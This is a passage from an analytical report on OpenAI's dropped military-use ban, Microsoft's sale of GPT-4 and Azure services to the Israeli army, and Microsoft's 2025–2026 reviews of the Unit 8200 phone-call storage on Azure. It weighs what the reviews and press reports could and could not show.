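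The war explains growth across all these services better than a change to OpenAI's website does. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commands the army's central computing unit, said that the ground invasion in late October 2023 overwhelmed the army's own systems. The army then turned to civilian companies for computing power and AI tools. Grim and Ahmed also found that military departments had considerable autonomy and could sign contracts from their own budgets. The policy change could have caused the January rise only if many separate units reacted to it, or if Microsoft had been limiting supply until then. None of the four outlets reported evidence of either.

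Monthly figures for Israeli use of GPT-4 alone, from October 2023 to March 2024, would be a much better test of whether the policy change mattered. If that use rose sharply in January but use of translation tools did not, the rise would be hard to attribute to wartime demand.

A more persuasive argument is that by dropping the ban, OpenAI gave up a public standard that it could have urged Microsoft to follow and that employees and journalists could have held OpenAI to. By January 2025, when The Guardian asked about Israel, the company could answer by citing its newer rule against weapons and injury. Reporters then had to show what the army was doing with the models, whereas under the old wording they could have asked why an army was using them at all.

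That was a real loss, although OpenAI had made little public use of the standard while it was in force. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) raised an American military intelligence agency's use of ChatGPT in May 2023, and OpenAI would not say how the ban applied. The Israeli purchases then ran for five months under the ban, with no reported objection from OpenAI. The only sign that OpenAI ever held an Israeli customer to stricter limits is the refusal of Unit 8200's request, which concerned OpenAI's own sales.

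How hard OpenAI could have pressed Microsoft depends on their contract. According to The Hans India, Microsoft had broad commercial licensing rights to OpenAI's technology in 2023. When the companies revised their agreement in October 2025, OpenAI said that Microsoft "continues to have exclusive IP rights". In April 2026, OpenAI announced a further amendment that made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, kept it running through 2032, and let OpenAI offer all its products through any cloud provider.

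Such broad rights suggest that Microsoft could choose its own customers. But a licence can come with conditions, and neither company said in its statements about Israel whether OpenAI could veto a sale or impose its usage policy. The companies' original 36-page contract became public as a trial exhibit, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). It dates from 2019, four years before GPT-4, so even if it had a clause on acceptable use, that clause might not have applied to what Microsoft sold in 2023.

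If OpenAI had a right to object to Microsoft selling GPT-4 to the Israeli army, deleting the ban removed its clearest ground for objecting, and the change mattered more than the dates suggest. If it had no such right, the army could have kept buying GPT-4 from Microsoft even if OpenAI had kept the ban throughout the war.

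## What Microsoft's inquiries found and could not see

Microsoft sold the Israeli army access to GPT-4 under Microsoft's terms, so it was better placed than OpenAI to check how the army used the model. Microsoft conducted two reviews in 2025. After the first, it said it had found no evidence that its technology had helped to target or harm people in Gaza. Four months later, with the second still under way, it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit.

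### The first review, May 2025

In its first review, Microsoft examined whether the Israeli military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI tools to target civilians or cause harm in Gaza, as press reports had suggested. It investigated internally and hired an outside firm to do more fact-finding. The work included interviewing dozens of employees and studying documents. On 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence "to date" of such use, and none that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms of service or AI code of conduct.

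Microsoft did not name the firm or publish its report. *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reports that the company also would not say whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military during the review. Microsoft declined to answer the AP's written questions about how its AI models helped translate, sort and analyse intelligence used to select targets.

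Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers or devices, or what the ministry does on Israel's government cloud, which other companies supply. Both gaps matter for targeting. If the army's air-gapped systems ran on its own equipment, Microsoft probably could not see what they did. And if an officer used Azure to find a conversation and then checked it against one of the army's in-house targeting systems, as the AP described, Microsoft would not have seen the second step.

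Microsoft also argued that militaries typically use their own software, or products from defence suppliers, for such surveillance and operations, and that it had not supplied software of this kind. That may well be true, but it doesn't rebut the AP's account, in which officers used general tools such as search and translation to prepare material for specialised systems.

Microsoft said it gave the Israeli government "limited emergency support" beyond its commercial agreements in the weeks after 7 October 2023, to help rescue hostages. This was the closest it came to acknowledging help with an operation. It said it approved some requests and refused others, but gave no details of either.

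### The phone calls on Azure

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* is based on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on internal Microsoft documents leaked to The Guardian.

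Unit 8200's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it defined as suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to keep the calls of millions. In late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit on a separate, customised area of Azure. Several Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 the Israeli military kept 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. That much space could hold about 200 million hours of recordings, but the reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

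Three Israeli intelligence sources said that the unit had used the collection over the previous two years to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) states that Israeli authorities used the data to "research and identify bombing targets". Planning a strike could mean checking the surroundings of a target the army has already chosen, while identifying a target is part of choosing it. Both are part of targeting, and the three sources described a direct use of data stored on Azure, so their account is better evidence of Azure's role than the AP had. Other sources defended the project, saying it had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives.

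None of this shows that the unit used an OpenAI model. The reporters described a store of audio files and did not say which software officers used to search or transcribe them. The army had bought a speech-to-text tool from Microsoft, but the investigation does not connect that purchase to these calls.

Microsoft told the reporters that it had never been aware of Unit 8200 using its services to surveil civilians or collect their calls. It said its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. After publication, the Israeli military said that Microsoft was not helping it store or process data and had not done so before, but within seven weeks Microsoft's own findings made that denial very hard to believe.

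### The Covington review and the disabled services

On 15 August 2025 Microsoft announced a second review, led by the American law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consulting firm, and promised to publish the factual findings. This review addressed a narrower question than the first. Microsoft described the allegation as the storage of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance, which it said its standard terms prohibit, and did not mention the sources' claim about air strikes.

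Access Now's *Human rights groups demand answers from Microsoft on its role* says that the same law firm, Covington, had also worked on the first review. Microsoft has not confirmed this. If it is true, Microsoft asked Covington to re-examine a customer whose conduct the firm had already reviewed without finding fault.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting (*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Some of it concerned the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands, and some concerned unspecified "AI services". Microsoft had therefore disabled some subscriptions held by a unit within the ministry, including some storage and AI services. Smith did not list the services or name the unit, which news reports identified as Unit 8200. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel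 continued.

The surveillance may have continued after the decision, which ended some of Microsoft's involvement. Sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

A criminal case in the United States has since offered possible evidence of what Azure held. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* describes court filings in the prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the October 7 attack. A representative of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to access the original recordings of his calls since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services where they were stored. If the report is accurate, an Israeli agency has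 confirmed that intercepted calls were stored on Microsoft's cloud. But the report comes from one small outlet, and it concerns evidence for a prosecution, not an air strike.

Microsoft published its final summary in June 2026. Covington had finished its work, and its factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft said it had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but did not report the ministry's answer. It also did not state outright that the ministry had broken the terms.

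Most of the remaining changes concern Microsoft's own procedures. The company is tightening the checks it makes before signing national security contracts and will review its policies when a conflict or a customer's project changes. Employees can now anonymously report concerns about how customers use its technology. Microsoft is also re-examining how it manages staff who hold security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.

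That last step may help explain why the first review found so little. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a commentary from a business and human rights institute, argues that the employees "who knew most told the least". This is plausible, since the first review relied partly on interviews, but the commentary gives no source for it. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use* cites people familiar with the inquiry as saying that investigators examined whether staff in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the army. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists there.

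### What business records can show

Nobody working for Microsoft opened the ministry's files during the Covington review. Smith said they read records including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Such records can show which services a customer bought, how much it used them and where it kept its data, but generally not what the data contained. A bill for translation looks the same whether the customer translated weather reports or intercepted calls, and a bill for GPT-4 reflects how much text the model processed, not what the text was about. Evidence of targeting would appear in these records only if somebody at Microsoft knew about the targeting and wrote it down.

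The "no evidence" finding of May 2025 is therefore weak evidence that Azure played no part in targeting. It has some value, because Microsoft's engineers worked closely with the army and could have mentioned such a use in an email or an interview. But the same review found no breach of the terms, and less than three months later journalists reported a vast store of intercepted calls. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that some of its sources had information Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

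The evidence Microsoft found reveals little about OpenAI. The "AI services" in the September announcement could be translation, speech-to-text, GPT-4 or some combination. In its public accounts of the two reviews, Microsoft does not name OpenAI, link any service to a particular strike, or say whether OpenAI has looked into the matter itself.

Reading the ministry's files on Azure might have shown whether soldiers gave GPT-4 intercepted calls, but not necessarily what happened next, because the target lists and records of decisions to strike could have been on Israel's own systems.

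### What the terms prohibit, and what Microsoft still sells

Microsoft described its terms differently at the start and end of this process. In May 2025, it said the terms rule out any use of its cloud or AI products that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations" or affects people in ways the law forbids. In June 2026, it said the terms prohibit "certain uses" and gave the mass surveillance of civilian populations as its example, but no longer mentioned harm. Both versions refer to human oversight and access controls.

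The terms may not have changed, since Microsoft presented surveillance only as an example, and the AI code it adopted in 2025 broadly bans inflicting harm. But the first description, read literally, would prohibit using Azure to help plan any air strike, even a lawful one, which is awkward for a company with military customers. Biesecker and colleagues took it to mean only harm that the law prohibits. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told them it was remarkable for a company to dictate terms of use to a government at war, and compared this to a tank manufacturer telling a country how it may use the tanks.

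The later description makes it easier for Microsoft to act against surveillance without taking a position on strikes. In the final summary, the company neither repeated nor withdrew its statement that it had found no evidence of targeting or harm.

Microsoft still sells the ministry software, professional services, Azure cloud services and Azure AI services, "including language translation". Microsoft gave the same list in May 2025, before it disabled any services. Microsoft doesn't specify whether the AI services include Azure OpenAI, so the public cannot tell whether the Israeli military still has access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft.

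In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of the year and that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale. Defence units had reportedly moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as desktop software.

### The demand for the full findings

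Access Now, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three other human rights groups wrote to Microsoft the day after its September decision. They welcomed the decision and asked the company to publish its full findings and examine its other contracts with Israeli authorities. Five of the six wrote again in May 2026. In Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, they said that Microsoft had not answered their earlier questions or disclosed which services it had suspended and which remained active.

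According to the letter, the evidence as a whole "strongly" suggests that the ministry used Microsoft's services to directly support lethal operations. That is a reasonable inference about Azure, given intelligence officers' accounts. The evidence that OpenAI's models were used this way is much weaker. The letter lists a large language model among the services the ministry bought, but its evidence about targeting concerns the storage, transcription and translation of intercepted calls.

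Another signatory, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, gave Microsoft more credit. EFF called the company's response a sign that accountability is possible and urged Amazon and Google to follow it. It still wanted Microsoft to disclose the scope of its findings, which services it had suspended and which safeguards remain. The June summary only partly met these demands, since it described the method and the planned reforms but not the suspended services. In December 2025, shareholders had rejected a proposal that would have required Microsoft to assess how well its human rights checks work.

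Microsoft says it leaves customer data alone because customers need to trust it with their files. Smith presented this as part of the same commitment to privacy that led the company to oppose mass surveillance. The argument has force because hospitals, banks and other governments also use Azure, and many would worry if Microsoft opened a customer's files whenever a newspaper made an allegation. In this case, the files may also include private conversations of people who never agreed to be recorded.

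But Microsoft could meet the groups' central request without reading those files. It could use the business records it has already examined to name the services it disabled and say whether they included OpenAI's models. It may owe the ministry some commercial confidentiality, but it has not given that as its reason for withholding the names.

### The departure of Microsoft's Israel manager

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, general manager of its Israeli subsidiary, would step down at the end of the month after four years in the post. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) praises the subsidiary's growth under him and says he will take up a new career in technology and AI, but does not mention an inquiry.

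Globes reported that Haimovich left after Microsoft's global management investigated the subsidiary's work with the ministry. The newspaper said headquarters was concerned that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems, and that the investigation extended to units other than 8200. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft France took over temporarily. Microsoft declined to respond to the report. Halverson noted in *Leader of Microsoft Israel to step down amid probe* that neither Haimovich nor the company had given any reason beyond the new career.

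Some later accounts treat the connection as settled. Ynet wrote that Microsoft had announced his departure "amid violations of the company's code of ethics", but that claim is not in the announcement. The timing and the detail in Globes make a link plausible, but Microsoft has not confirmed one. In the Globes account, the dispute was about what the subsidiary told headquarters, and nothing in it concerns OpenAI's models.
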